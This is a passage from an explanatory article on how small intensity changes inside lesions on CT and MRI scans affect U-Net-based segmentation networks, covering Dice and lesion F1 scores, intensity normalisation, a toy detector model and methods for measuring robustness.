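# How small intensity changes inside a lesion affect medical image segmentation networks, and what this means for clinical reliability

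## Lesion brightness, contrast and segmentation masks

Medical image segmentation means marking which part of a scan belongs to a given structure. When the structure is a lesion (an area of abnormal tissue, such as a tumour, stroke damage or a multiple sclerosis plaque), doctors can use the marked region to measure the disease, plan treatment and follow its progress. Drawing the region by hand, slice by slice, is slow, and experts often disagree about its boundary. Neural networks trained on expert drawings can mark the region in seconds.

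A segmentation network works only from the numbers stored in the scan, which vary with the scanner and its settings as well as with the disease. Some experiments suggest that a change in a lesion that a radiologist would hardly notice can make a network miss the lesion, while others find only slight or gradual effects. It is still unclear how often sharp failures occur.

A small stroke may change CT intensity by only a few Hounsfield units (HU), the standard CT scale. In *Improved Visualization and Quantification of Net Water Uptake*, Schön, Wahl and colleagues (2023) studied 34 patients with a small infarct (tissue damaged by a blocked vessel) in the thalamus, deep in the brain. They located each infarct on MRI, then measured the CT intensity there and at the mirrored spot on the healthy side. The infarcts averaged 29.6 HU, against 33.3 HU in healthy tissue. Three neuroradiologists who read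 the plain CT scans found 11 of the 34 infarcts, although the request form had told them what to look for. Routine reading had caught two. Specialists therefore often miss a difference of 3.7 HU, at least in lesions this small (0.35 cm³ on average), where image noise easily hides it.

### From scan to mask

A CT or MRI scan is a three-dimensional grid of voxels, each storing one number, its intensity. On CT, this number measures how strongly the tissue weakens X-rays. The Hounsfield scale sets water at 0 Hounsfield units (HU) and air at −1000, which makes values comparable between scanners. The scale covers about 2000 units, but the human eye can distinguish no more than about 40 shades, according to *Cerebral ischemia detection using deep learning techniques*. Radiologists therefore view CT through a window, a narrow range of HU stretched from black to white. Schön and colleagues' standard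 window was 60 HU wide. With 40 shades across that window, each shade spans 1.5 HU, and the average infarct would differ from healthy tissue by two or three shades. A network isn't limited in this way because it reads the stored numbers directly.

MRI has no equivalent scale. Its intensities depend on the scan settings and on a scaling factor. *Simulation of acquisition shifts* (Posselt, Avci and colleagues, 2024) notes that the image file does not record this factor. The same tissue may have an intensity of 400 on one MRI scan and 900 on another.

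Most networks that turn these numbers into a mask, the set of voxels marked as lesion, descend from the U-Net, which Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox (2015) introduced in *U-Net* for microscope images. Its first half, the encoder, applies small filters called convolutions. Each computes a weighted sum over a 3-by-3 block of pixels, and the network sets negative results to zero. After every two convolutions, the encoder halves the width and height of the image by keeping the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, and doubles the number of filters. Each remaining value then covers a wider area, which adds context but makes position less exact. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the image again step by step. Skip connections copy the encoder's intermediate results at each scale to the decoder, so fine detail, such as a lesion's edge, can reach the output without passing through the coarsest levels.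 Later versions work on volumes instead of slices. Azad, Aghdam and colleagues (2022) report in *Medical Image Segmentation Review* that nine of the top ten entries to a 2021 kidney tumour competition used a 3D U-Net.

nnU-Net, presented by Isensee, Jaeger and colleagues (2019) in *Automated Design of Deep Learning Methods for Biomedical Image Segmentation*, is the most relevant version of U-Net here. It keeps the plain U-Net almost unchanged and uses fixed rules to choose the other settings, including image preparation, patch size and network depth, from the properties of the training data. It set a new best result on 29 of the 49 structures they tested. In *Clinically-Informed Preprocessing Improves Stroke Segmentation in Low-Resource Settings*, Heras Rivera et al. (2025) still rank U-Net-based networks as the state of the art, despite the development of transformers and diffusion models.

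For each voxel the last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With two classes, a lesion score a_L and a background score a_B give

p(lesion) = exp(a_L) / (exp(a_L) + exp(a_B)).

A cut-off, usually 0.5, then turns the probabilities into a mask. Many systems average several probability maps first. For example, ISLA, a stroke program for diffusion MRI (Roca, Daouairi and colleagues, 2026), averages the maps of eight networks and marks voxels above 0.5 as lesion. The mask doesn't show how close each voxel was to the cut-off. Voxels at 0.51 and 0.99 both become lesion, while a voxel at 0.49 becomes background.

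### Contrast and texture

Lesion contrast is the difference in mean intensity between a lesion and the tissue around it. It can be negative or positive. An ischaemic stroke is usually darker than healthy brain on CT, while a multiple sclerosis lesion is brighter than its surroundings on FLAIR, the type of MRI doctors most often use to look for it. Texture is the fine spatial pattern of intensities within a region. An evenly speckled lesion and one with a dark core and a bright rim can have the same mean but different textures. Posselt and colleagues simulate scans by computing each tissue's signal from physics and adding a texture map for noise, artefacts and other local variation. They keep texture separate from the mean by assuming that it averages to zero within a pure tissue.

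A given contrast stands out more when the intensities on either side vary less. Moreau and colleagues (2025), in *Contrast quality control for segmentation task based on deep learning models*, measure this with Fisher's ratio,

F = (mean of lesion − mean of background)² / (variance of lesion + variance of background).

Roca and colleagues use a contrast-to-noise ratio, which is the absolute difference between the two means divided by the square root of the summed variances. This equals the square root of Fisher's ratio when both measures use the same regions. The Fisher's ratio threshold of 0.05 that Moreau and colleagues propose for stroke CT therefore corresponds to a contrast-to-noise ratio of about 0.22.

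The same value of the ratio F can correspond to quite different contrasts in HU. For example, if intensities have a standard deviation of 6 HU in both lesion and background, F is 0.05 at a contrast of 1.9 HU and 0.19 at 3.7 HU. If the standard deviation is 12 HU, F is just under 0.05 at a contrast of 3.7 HU.

The two studies use different regions, so squaring an ISLA value does not give a Fisher's ratio directly comparable with the CT threshold. Moreau and colleagues work slice by slice and compare the stroke with healthy tissue in the same hemisphere, excluding pixels below 15 or above 80 HU. Roca and colleagues compare the whole lesion with a surrounding ring of brain tissue 2 to 10 mm from its boundary. Fisher's ratio also assumes roughly normal distributions with similar variances. Both measures ignore spatial arrangement, so shuffling the voxels inside a lesion would destroy its texture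 without changing F.

### Dice score and lesion F1 score

The usual measure of a mask's accuracy is the Dice score, which compares the network's mask A with an expert's mask G:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ G| / (|A| + |G|).

The vertical bars denote the number of voxels, and A ∩ G is the overlap. If an expert marks 100 voxels and the network marks 50 of them and nothing else, the Dice score is 2 × 50 / (50 + 100) = 0.67, which is only a third below a perfect score of 1 even though the network missed half the lesion.

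The Dice score can stay high even when a network misses most of a patient's lesions. If a patient has one lesion of 960 voxels and four of 10 voxels each, a network that marks the large one perfectly and misses the other four still scores 0.98. Basit, Rashid and colleagues (2026) report a milder real case in *Rethinking Evaluation of Multiple Sclerosis (MS) Lesion Segmentation Models*. On two patients' scans, nnU-Net reached a respectable Dice score of about 0.78, but the lesions it missed were mostly small. Small lesions matter in multiple sclerosis because they may be the only sign of early disease.

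The lesion F1 score counts whole lesions instead. It combines recall (the share of true lesions that the network finds) with precision (the share of its reported lesions that are real):

lesion F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision).

In the example with five lesions, recall is 0.2, precision is 1 and the lesion F1 score is 0.33. The name can be confusing because "F1 score" on its own is also a synonym for the Dice score (*Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, 2023), which is an F1 score over voxels.

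Studies use different rules to decide whether a network has found a lesion. Basit and colleagues split each mask into connected clumps of voxels, then pair clumps one to one, best overlap first. They accept a pair only if the overlap exceeds 35% of the two clumps' combined area. *SegHeD+* (2024), another study of multiple sclerosis, requires the network's mask to cover at least 10% of the true lesion's volume and also sets an upper limit. If an intensity change shrinks a network's mask to a fifth of the lesion, Basit and colleagues would count the lesion as missed and the remaining fragment as a false alarm, but under the *SegHeD+* rule the lesion would count as found. Reports that a network "lost" a lesion therefore need to be read with the matching rule in mind.

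### Intensity normalisation

Before a scan enters the network, software rescales its intensities, and this step decides which changes reach the network at all. For MRI, nnU-Net by default applies z-scoring to each image separately. It subtracts the image's own mean m and divides by its own standard deviation s:

z = (I − m) / s.

Where a large part of the image is empty, it uses only the voxels that are not. Now replace every intensity I by aI + b, with a above 0. The mean becomes am + b and the standard deviation becomes as, so that

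z = (aI + b − am − b) / (as) = (I − m) / s.

Uniformly brightening an MRI scan before z-scoring leaves the network's input unchanged, so it doesn't test the network's own robustness. This cancellation is useful in practice because MRI intensities have arbitrary units. *Comparison of intensity normalization methods in prostate, brain, and breast cancer* found that z-scoring and two other methods made images comparable across hospitals, manufacturers and field strengths.

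nnU-Net normalises CT differently because CT units have physical meaning, which per-image z-scoring would discard. It clips every scan to the range between the 0.5 and 99.5 percentiles of the intensities of all labelled structures in the training set, then subtracts one fixed mean and divides by one fixed standard deviation. This does not remove a uniform shift. If the fixed standard deviation is 10 HU, a shift of 5 HU changes the normalised value of every unclipped voxel by 0.5.

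Instance normalisation inside the network removes part of that shift. nnU-Net applies it after each convolution, z-scoring each filter's output over the patch being processed. If every intensity I in a CT scan becomes aI + b, the first convolution produces a scaled and shifted copy of its usual output, and the first instance normalisation removes most of that scaling and shifting. Some remains because clipping makes the change non-uniform before the first convolution, holding air and dense bone at the ends of the intensity range while soft tissue values move.

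Neither scheme cancels a change confined to the lesion. Suppose every lesion voxel on an MRI scan rises by d and the lesion fills 1% of the brain. The image mean then rises by d/100. Ignoring a small change in the standard deviation s, the lesion is 0.99 d/s higher after z-scoring and the rest of the brain is 0.01 d/s lower, so the gap between them changes by the full d/s. Large tumours shift the image's mean and standard deviation more. Z-scoring each patch separately, as *Improving the U-Net Configuration for Automated Delineation of Head and Neck Cancer* (2025) does, also makes these shifts larger, because a lesion fills more of a patch than of a whole scan.

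### Lesion-only, whole-image and adversarial changes

Experiments on this subject alter scans in three ways, and much of the apparent disagreement between them may come from comparing unlike changes.

A lesion-only change alters intensities only inside the lesion. Moreau and colleagues used such changes to enlarge their training set, darkening strokes on CT by 2 HU in each of three rounds. They left a border row of pixels unchanged because an abrupt step at the edge would create an artificial outline around the lesion. Tests need the same precaution, since a network might respond to the outline instead of the brightness. A uniform lesion-only shift changes the numerator of Fisher's ratio but neither variance, so it is the most direct test of whether lesion contrast drives the mask.

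The effect of a whole-image change on the lesion depends on the type of change. A uniform change aI + b multiplies the numerator and denominator of Fisher's ratio, F, by the same a², so F stays the same. Added noise leaves the mean contrast alone but raises both variances, which lowers F. Blur smooths away texture and mixes the lesion's edge into its surroundings. Posselt and colleagues simulated changes in scanner settings by generating FLAIR scans at seven echo times and seven inversion times, two timing settings that control how brightly each tissue appears. Each tissue responds according to its own magnetic properties, so no single a and b describes the result. Lesion contrast also changes, and z-scoring cannot restore it.

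An adversarial perturbation is a small image change computed to cause the largest error in a particular network. The attacker typically calculates how changing each voxel affects the network's error, then shifts every voxel in the direction that increases the error, up to a set limit. The pattern can cover the lesion, the healthy tissue or both, and it may barely alter the lesion's mean intensity. A successful attack proves that a damaging change of that size exists, but scanners and disease may never produce it.

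## Why a small change inside a lesion can change the whole mask

A 2 HU change is smaller than the random noise in a single voxel of a thin CT slice, yet in theory it can remove most of a lesion's mask. A detector finds a faint lesion by combining weak evidence from many voxels, and brightening the lesion shifts all of that evidence in the same direction. This argument and its numbers come from calculations for a simplified detector, and nobody has measured those numbers on a real network.

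### A detector that averages voxels

Suppose a large stroke is 3 HU darker than the brain around it, and every voxel has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 7 HU.

Both values are realistic. In *Assessing Brain Tissue Viability on Nonenhanced Computed Tomography After Ischemic Stroke*, Alzahrani, Zhang and colleagues (2023) measured 206 areas of damage in 142 patients. The penumbra, threatened tissue that treatment may still save, averaged 34.7 HU, against 37.3 HU on the healthy side. The core, already beyond saving, averaged 29.6 HU against 37.5 HU. The toy lesion is therefore slightly darker than typical penumbra and much less dark than typical core. In *Deep learning reconstruction for improving the visualization of acute brain infarct*, Okimoto, Yasaka and colleagues (2023) measured noise of 3.4 HU in white matter on 4 mm slices reconstructed with a standard method.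 Noise is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of slice thickness, so a 1 mm slice would have about 7 HU.

A detector that looked at one voxel at a time would barely distinguish lesion from healthy brain here. With a cut-off halfway between the two, at 1.5 HU darker than normal, it would mark 58% of lesion voxels as lesion, but also 42% of healthy ones.

If the detector averages the 14-by-14 square of voxels around each voxel, and the 196 values are independent, the noise falls by a factor of √196 = 14, to 0.5 HU. The detector marks a voxel as lesion if this average is at least 1.5 HU darker than normal brain. Inside the lesion, the averages centre on 3 HU darker, three standard deviations beyond the cut-off, so the detector finds Φ(3) = 99.87% of the lesion. Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. In healthy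 tissue, the averages centre on 0 HU, three standard deviations short of the cut-off, and 0.135% of them cross it by chance. If the healthy area is 100 times the lesion's, these false alarms cover an area 13.5% as large as the lesion.

With the lesion's area set to 1 and the share found written as t, the Dice score is

Dice = 2t / (t + 0.135 + 1).

For t = 0.9987 this gives 1.997 / 2.134 = 0.94.

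Next, brighten only the lesion by b HU. Its contrast shrinks to 3 − b, and the share found becomes

t = Φ((3 − b − 1.5) / 0.5) = Φ(3 − 2b).

The healthy brain is unchanged, so the false alarms stay at 0.135. Brightening the lesion by 1 HU gives t = Φ(1) = 0.841 and a Dice score of 1.683 / 1.976 = 0.85. Fisher's ratio is F = (3 − b)² / (7² + 7²).

| Brightening (HU) | Remaining contrast (HU) | Share of lesion found | Dice score | Fisher's ratio |
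|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.092 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.841 | 0.85 | 0.041 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.500 | 0.61 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.25 | 0.010 |

After 1 HU, Fisher's ratio is already below the 0.05 threshold of Moreau and colleagues, yet the Dice score is still 0.85. The ratio describes single voxels, while the detector works with averages. If it averages n voxels, then

(contrast / noise of the average)² = 2nF.

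For the original lesion, the squared separation is 2 × 196 × 0.092 = 36, so lesion and brain are six standard deviations apart. A detector that averaged fewer voxels would fail at a higher Fisher's ratio (F). Any threshold on F therefore depends on the network and the lesion's size as well as its contrast.

### What makes the curve steep

The first 0.5 HU of brightening lowers the toy detector's Dice score by only 0.01, but increasing the brightening from 1 to 2 HU lowers it by 0.6. The hard cut-off is part of the reason, because the detector labels an average of 1.6 HU as lesion but not an average of 1.4 HU. A real network's probabilities may change smoothly, but the mask changes only where they cross 0.5.

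The predictions for different voxels also depend on some of the same input voxels. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes how tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large change in the output. Suppose a weighted sum has n inputs and its weights have an average size of m. If each input changes by ε in the direction of its weight, the sum changes by εmn, whereas random changes mostly cancel. In the toy model every weight is 1/196, so brightening the lesion by 2 HU moves each average by the full 2 HU, which is four times the noise in that average. Adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2 HU to each lesion voxel would typically move an average by only 2/14 = 0.14 HU, and the Dice score would stay at 0.94.

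Neighbouring voxels also fail together because they share evidence. The squares around two adjacent voxels share 182 of their 196 voxels, so their averages are nearly equal and usually fall on the same side of the cut-off. If a lesion is not much larger than one square, a change that removes part of it from the mask will tend to remove all of it.

Real networks also share evidence across a receptive field, the part of the image that can influence the result at one voxel. dos Santos Silva and Comin (2026), in *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation*, trained U-Nets to outline blood vessels and measured how much of this field the networks effectively used. The effective width levelled off at about 20 pixels, not far from the toy detector's 14. Loos, Pardasani and Awasthi (2024), in *Demystifying the Effect of Receptive Field Size in U-Net Models*, compared ten U-Nets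 of equal size with receptive fields from 54 to 570 pixels wide. The smallest field was enough for lungs in X-rays, which stand out clearly. Accuracy on the five datasets with low-contrast targets, such as nerves on ultrasound, rose as the field grew. This fits the idea that faint targets require evidence from a wider area, although a wider field also lets a network use shape and position.

Finally, the lesion's contrast starts near the detector's cut-off. An average core lesion, with a contrast of 7.9 HU, would still have 5.9 HU after brightening by 2 HU, and its Dice score would stay at 0.94. An average penumbral lesion starts with a contrast of only 2.6 HU, so its Dice score with the same detector would fall from 0.93 to 0.68 after brightening by 1 HU and to 0.06 after 2 HU.

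More training data would not necessarily remove this weakness. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) analysed a classifier that averages d weak features. Each feature has a noise of 1 and a mean of +η or −η, depending on the class. They proved that the classifier is more than 99% accurate if η is at least 3/√d, but that shifting every feature by 2η towards the wrong class reduces its accuracy to below 1%. The toy detector has exactly this minimum η, because half the contrast, 1.5 HU, divided by the noise of 7 HU is 0.214, or 3/√196. A shift of 2η is therefore 3 HU, the whole contrast.

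Tsipras and colleagues then added one more robust feature that is right 95% of the time. Any classifier that reaches 99% accuracy on such data must rely on the weak features, and its accuracy under the worst shift is at most 19%. By analogy, a segmentation network might have a fairly reliable cue such as shape and still depend on faint intensity differences, because they improve its score on ordinary scans.

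### Smooth averages and abrupt failures

Averaging over many patients could hide this steepness. Suppose the contrasts in a group of patients are spread evenly between 2 and 8 HU. Brightening every lesion by the same amount then pushes the faintest below the cut-off first, followed by the others in order of contrast. Between 2 and 5 HU of brightening, the group's average Dice score falls by about 0.16 per HU, whereas each lesion's own score falls by 0.6 as its contrast drops from 2 to 1 HU. The average falls more slowly because the lesions fail at different amounts of brightening.

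The toy model's Dice scores are effectively averages because they use the expected share of the lesion found. If a lesion always vanished as a whole, half of such lesions would be lost at 1.5 HU of brightening. With false alarms held at 0.135, the other half would still score 0.94. The mean would be 0.47, but each patient would score either 0 or 0.94.

Differences between patients also make any contrast threshold less sharp. Moreau and colleagues used an algorithm to sort CT slices into two groups by contrast and segmentation accuracy. The groups had mean Fisher's ratios of 0.039 and 0.101, but they overlapped, and the network segmented some low-contrast slices well. One possible reason, based on the formula 2nF, is that a large faint lesion gives a network more voxels to combine than a small one.

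### Why real networks may do better or worse

The toy detector uses only one cue, mean intensity, and treats healthy brain as uniform. But grey and white matter differ by 5 to 10 HU, according to Paprottka, Kupfer and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of dose reduction and iterative model reconstruction on multi-detector CT imaging*. A fixed cut-off of 1.5 HU would mistake normal white matter for a stroke, so a useful network has to judge each voxel by its place in the brain. It can then use other cues, such as a blurred border between grey and white matter or a difference from the opposite side of the brain.

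Displaced anatomy is another cue, because swelling can flatten the brain's folds before the tissue looks darker. Alzahrani and colleagues found 72 brain regions with swelling but no visible darkening, and blood-flow scans showed that 70 of them were penumbra. Changing the intensity only inside the lesion leaves this swelling in place, so a network that had learned to use it could still find the stroke.

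Shape could help in the same way, but Zhang and Mazurowski (2023), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Rarely Learn Shape for Semantic Segmentation*, found that U-Nets learn it only when no easier cue is available. They trained networks on artificial images in which the target polygon always had the same shape, and measured accuracy as the overlap of the predicted and true masks divided by their combined area. Replacing the textures lowered this score only from 0.99 to 0.97 when shape was the only cue, but from 0.99 to 0.29 when the targets also had characteristic textures. The network that relied on shape also scored at least 0.9 when the brightness of the target and background changed. This protection may not carry over to lesions, which have no fixed outline. Zhang and Mazurowski also note that intensity may be the most reliable cue for brain tumours.

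Borders seem to help too. dos Santos Silva and Comin found that removing brightness information from small image patches harmed a classifier less if the patches included a vessel's edge.

Using several MRI sequences should also make a network more robust to small intensity changes. Suppose a detector averages two sequences with independent noise, each equivalent to the toy CT scan, and the lesion fades by 2 HU in only one of them. The combined contrast falls from 3 to 2 HU, but averaging reduces the noise from 0.5 to 0.35 HU. The Dice score is 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the faded sequence alone. A network that relies mainly on one sequence would lose this benefit.

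The effect could be worse in practice than in this model. Noise in neighbouring CT voxels is partly correlated, so averaging removes less of it than the model assumes. The model also ignores the lesion's edges. At a straight edge, half of the averaging square lies in healthy brain, so the average contrast is exactly 1.5 HU. After 1 HU of brightening, the mask's edge would retreat by about 3.5 voxels. This matters little in a large lesion but could erase a small one.

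Training on a narrow range of intensities may be more damaging. If all the training lesions are about 3 HU darker than brain, a cut-off near 1.5 HU works well, and a lower one would not improve performance on the training data. The network might also learn an upper limit on the difference and reject lesions that are unusually dark.

A network might also rely on texture, such as a fine pattern typical of diseased tissue, and fail when a small edit disturbs that pattern, even if the mean intensity stays the same. This is only a hypothesis, and it comes largely from tests of classifiers that name the object in a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues gave such networks images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, and the networks mostly named the object that the texture came from. But Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards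 texture*, argue that this design favoured texture, partly because the texture filled the background as well as the object. They removed one cue at a time instead. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they scrambled local shapes. In medical images, smoothing had a moderate effect on tissue slides and blood cells and little effect on photographs of skin and the retina.

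There is less evidence from segmentation. *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition for Image Classification* (2025) describes the balance of shape and texture in segmentation networks as underexplored, and finds that both matter. In the vessel study by dos Santos Silva and Comin, shuffling the pixels of patches taken from inside vessels or from the background lowered a small classifier's accuracy by 0.1%. Removing brightness differences as well as texture lowered it by 7.1%. For those images at least, mean intensity mattered more than texture, as in the toy model. A later section covers tests that alter training or skip connections, which address the question more directly.

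It is also uncertain how closely a simple weighted average resembles a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to small changes because they behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found strongly non-linear behaviour even for small changes to an image, especially in adversarial directions. So although the toy model shows that a simple mechanism is enough to produce sharp failure, real networks may fail for a different reason.

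### Fragility and lost information

A network is fragile only if the scan still contains enough information to find the lesion and the network fails to use it. A lower Dice score after an edit does not show this by itself, because the edit may have removed that information. If brightening removes all 3 HU of contrast and the texture matches healthy tissue, the intensities no longer mark the border, and no reader could draw it. Swelling might still show that there is a stroke, but not exactly where it ends.

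The toy detector's performance collapses at 2 HU mostly because the image loses information about the lesion. The remaining contrast of 1 HU is only twice the noise of a 14-by-14 average, and even the best cut-off would raise the Dice score only from 0.25 to 0.32.

The answer changes if the lesion is large enough for averages over 28-by-28 squares, which have a noise of 0.25 HU. A detector with a cut-off of 0.75 HU would find 84% of the brightened lesion and score 0.85, while one with the old cut-off of 1.5 HU would find 2% and score 0.04. Both detectors use the same averages from the same altered scan, so the failure at 1.5 HU is entirely due to the detector's fragility. The lower cut-off causes more false alarms, and on the original scan the sturdier detector scores 0.94 while the fragile one scores almost 1. Training that rewards accuracy only on lesions of the original contrast would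 therefore favour the fragile detector.

To tell the two apart, researchers can give the same altered scans to other readers, such as experts who have not seen the originals or a network trained on fainter lesions. If any of them can outline the lesion reliably, the information was still there. If they all fail, the result is less clear, because people can miss what measurement detects, as Schön and colleagues' neuroradiologists did with most of the small infarcts. *Feasibility and diagnostic accuracy of using brain attenuation changes on CT* notes that the damage is often invisible to the naked eye in the first hours after a stroke, but the scan may still contain a trace of it. Simulated lesions allow a stricter test because the experimenter knows their contrast, noise and outline, and so can calculate the best achievable score and compare the network's score with it.

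The distinction also matters for changes that scanners cause. Okimoto and colleagues reconstructed the same raw CT data in two ways. The average contrast between infarct and white matter was 9.9 HU in the first version, with noise of 3.4 HU, and 13.5 HU in the second, with noise of 2.2 HU. Software alone can therefore change contrast by more than the toy lesion's entire 3 HU. Their radiologists tended to see the infarcts more clearly in the second version, so a network that did worse on the first would not necessarily be fragile.

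### What experiments can test

If networks behave like the toy detector, segmentation accuracy on a single lesion should stay almost level as the lesion fades, then drop within 1 or 2 HU as much of the lesion disappears from the mask at once. The drop should come earlier for lesions that start out faint. Average accuracy over many patients should fall more gradually. If a network instead lost small pieces of each lesion at a steady rate, that would be evidence against the toy detector as a model of how networks behave.

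The direction of the change can also help explain why a network fails. Darkening a lesion that is already darker than brain increases its contrast, so it should not make the toy detector miss the lesion. A network that misses the lesion whether it is darkened or brightened may have learned too narrow a range of intensities, or may depend on a pattern that any edit disturbs. Shuffling the voxels inside a large lesion, which destroys only its texture, would help distinguish these explanations. It should cause a network that relies on texture to fail but would barely change the toy detector's output.

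Random noise inside the lesion should do much less damage than a uniform shift of the same size per voxel. Retraining on fainter lesions should restore accuracy where the network failed because it was too sensitive to small intensity changes, but it cannot recover a border that is no longer in the scan.

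## How sensitivity to lesion intensity is measured

Researchers measure sensitivity to lesion intensity by changing a lesion's intensity in steps, running the same network on each version of the scan, and plotting the accuracy of its masks against the size of the change. *RIDGE* (2024), a checklist for segmentation studies, recommends measuring how scores respond to minor changes in the image. The curve depends heavily on how researchers alter the lesion and how they score the masks.

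### Choosing the region and the change

Researchers usually edit the area inside the expert's mask, but a uniform edit suits only a fairly uniform lesion. In *Simulated diagnostic performance of low-field MRI*, Arnold, Baldassano and colleagues (2021) faded brain tumours in steps of 20% until their mean intensity matched that of healthy tissue in the same slice. They adjusted each labelled part of the tumour separately and used only the more homogeneous half of the patients, because a patchy tumour can stand out even when its mean matches its surroundings. They also trained a new classifier at every step, which measures how much information about the tumour remains in the scan. Testing how fragile a network is requires using the same trained network at every step.

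The type of change matters too. Rangnekar, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *Tumor-aware augmentation with task-guided attention analysis improves rectal cancer segmentation*, altered tumours in training scans by replacing each tumour voxel's intensity I with

I′ = αI + β.

Adding β shifts a lesion's mean intensity but preserves its texture, while multiplying by α changes both. For example, α = 0.8 reduces a lesion's mean from 100 to 80 and its standard deviation from 10 to 8. Random values of α and β suit training, but a test that varies both at once can't show which one caused a failure.

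The edit should come before the network's own preprocessing, as in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi, 2026), because a hospital would use the network and its preprocessing together. Clipping may then remove part of the edit, so a network can seem robust to a change that it never fully received. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026) added bright spots to test images and excluded any spot that kept less than half of its intended contrast after clipping. This left 157 to 197 of the 200 images for each type of spot.

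### Units for the size of a change

Whether a change is small depends on the unit. The table shows what a 2 HU change means for three lesions. For the two strokes, it uses the average contrasts that Alzahrani and colleagues measured and the noise in Okimoto and colleagues' 4 mm slices. The third lesion is the faintest type in *RIQE* (2026), an artificial disc 10 HU brighter than the surrounding abdominal tissue, in a CT image with 28.9 HU of added noise.

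| Lesion | Contrast (HU) | Noise (HU) | 2 HU in standard deviations of noise | 2 HU as a share of contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke penumbra | 2.6 | 3.4 | 0.59 | 77% |
| Stroke core | 7.9 | 3.4 | 0.59 | 25% |
| Disc in abdomen | 10 | 28.9 | 0.07 | 20% |

A change of only 0.35 standard deviations would remove all of the disc's contrast. In the brain scans, a 2 HU change is more than 0.35 standard deviations. Hounsfield units are best for comparing an edit with differences between scanners, while the share of contrast removed shows how close the lesion is to vanishing.

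In MRI studies, researchers often measure intensity changes in standard deviations, but they calculate those standard deviations from different sets of intensities. *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026) added noise of 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 standard deviations of all brain intensities, a measure that includes the differences between tissues. If that standard deviation is 100 units, a shift of 0.2 is 20 units, which is 40% of the contrast of a lesion 50 units brighter than its surroundings but only 10% for a lesion 200 units brighter.

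The share of contrast depends on which surrounding tissue the lesion is compared with. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) uses a ring within 3 mm of the lesion, while Roca and colleagues' ring extends to 10 mm. The first study does not report contrast for lesions under 10 voxels because the estimate is unreliable.

Other benchmarks do not define severity in physical units. Mielcarz and colleagues chose their severity levels by eye, and *MedFM-Robust* (2026) sets them by the similarity between the original and altered images. Similarity averaged over the whole image would barely change if only the lesion were altered.

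### Blending the border

An intensity edit that stops abruptly at the edge of the lesion mask can leave an outline that shows the network where the lesion is. Suppose a stroke is 3 HU darker than the brain around it, and the expert's mask extends one voxel too far. Brightening everything inside the mask by 3 HU hides the stroke but leaves a thin outline of healthy brain that is 3 HU too bright. If the mask is one voxel too small, a dark outline remains instead. A network that uses the outline to find the lesion will seem more robust to the intensity change than it is.

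Such edges can affect a network even if people hardly see them. *Cut, Paste and Learn* (2017) pasted objects into photographs to train detectors, and seemingly subtle artefacts at the borders substantially reduced the detectors' performance. Training on the same scene with several kinds of blending taught the detectors to ignore the borders and raised their average precision by 8 points.

A simple remedy is to taper the edit:

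I′(x) = I(x) + d × w(x),

where d is the intended shift and the weight w falls smoothly from 1 inside the lesion to 0 at its border. Soft Poisson Blending, from *Self-supervised Brain Lesion Generation for Effective Data Augmentation of Medical Images* (2024), instead solves an equation that matches the lesion's border to the surrounding brain and keeps a natural pattern inside. For simulated scans, researchers can edit the lesion before they add the scanner's blur, as they did for five PET lesions in *A method for model-free partial volume correction in oncological PET*. Tapering has a cost in small lesions, where much of the volume lies near the border and receives less than the full shift. The response curve should therefore use the mean change that the lesion actually received.

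Researchers can check whether an edit looks real by showing it to a physician. In *LesionStudio* (2026), a physician found 26 of 30 artificial lesions and 29 real ones. The physician's confidence ratings separated artificial from real lesions no better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.49 (0.5 is chance). The 95% confidence interval, 0.34 to 0.64, does not rule out a modest ability to tell them apart. A network might also respond to differences that a physician can't see, so researchers should brighten a patch of healthy brain in the same way. If a stroke network marks the patch's rim, the border is acting as a cue.

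### Accuracy and consistency

Researchers can compare the mask on the edited scan with two references. If A(x) is the network's mask after a change of size x, and G is the expert's mask, then

accuracy = Dice(A(x), G)

consistency = Dice(A(x), A(0)).

Researchers can measure consistency on any scan because it doesn't require expert labels. But a network that marks the same wrong spot before and after the edit has a consistency of 1 and an accuracy of 0.

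One segmentation network can be more consistent than another but less accurate. *SIAM* (2026) compares programs that outline anatomical structures, rather than lesions, on head scans. For grey matter, SynthSeg's accuracy was 84.8% and its consistency between two scanning sessions was 93.6%, while GOUHFI's accuracy was 91.7% and its consistency was 91.8%. The reference masks came from older software with its own biases, which may account for some of SynthSeg's apparent error.

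High consistency does limit how far accuracy can fall. The Jaccard index J, which is the overlap of two masks divided by their combined area, equals Dice / (2 − Dice), and 1 − J obeys the triangle inequality:

1 − J(A(x), G) ≤ [1 − J(A(x), A(0))] + [1 − J(A(0), G)].

If a network starts with an accuracy of 0.85 and its consistency after the edit is 0.95, its new accuracy is at least 0.78.

To measure accuracy after an intensity edit, researchers normally compare the network's output with the expert's original mask, because the edit doesn't move the disease. This becomes debatable once the lesion is invisible. *TriALS* (Elbatel, Ghonim and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on liver tumours in CT scans taken without an injected contrast agent. On the Egyptian patients, the best Dice score was 0.471 against masks that also drew on scans with the agent, but 0.552 against masks of what radiologists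 could see on the plain scan. The masks of visible disease are a fairer test of fragility, while the fuller masks measure how much disease the network finds.

### Scoring each lesion

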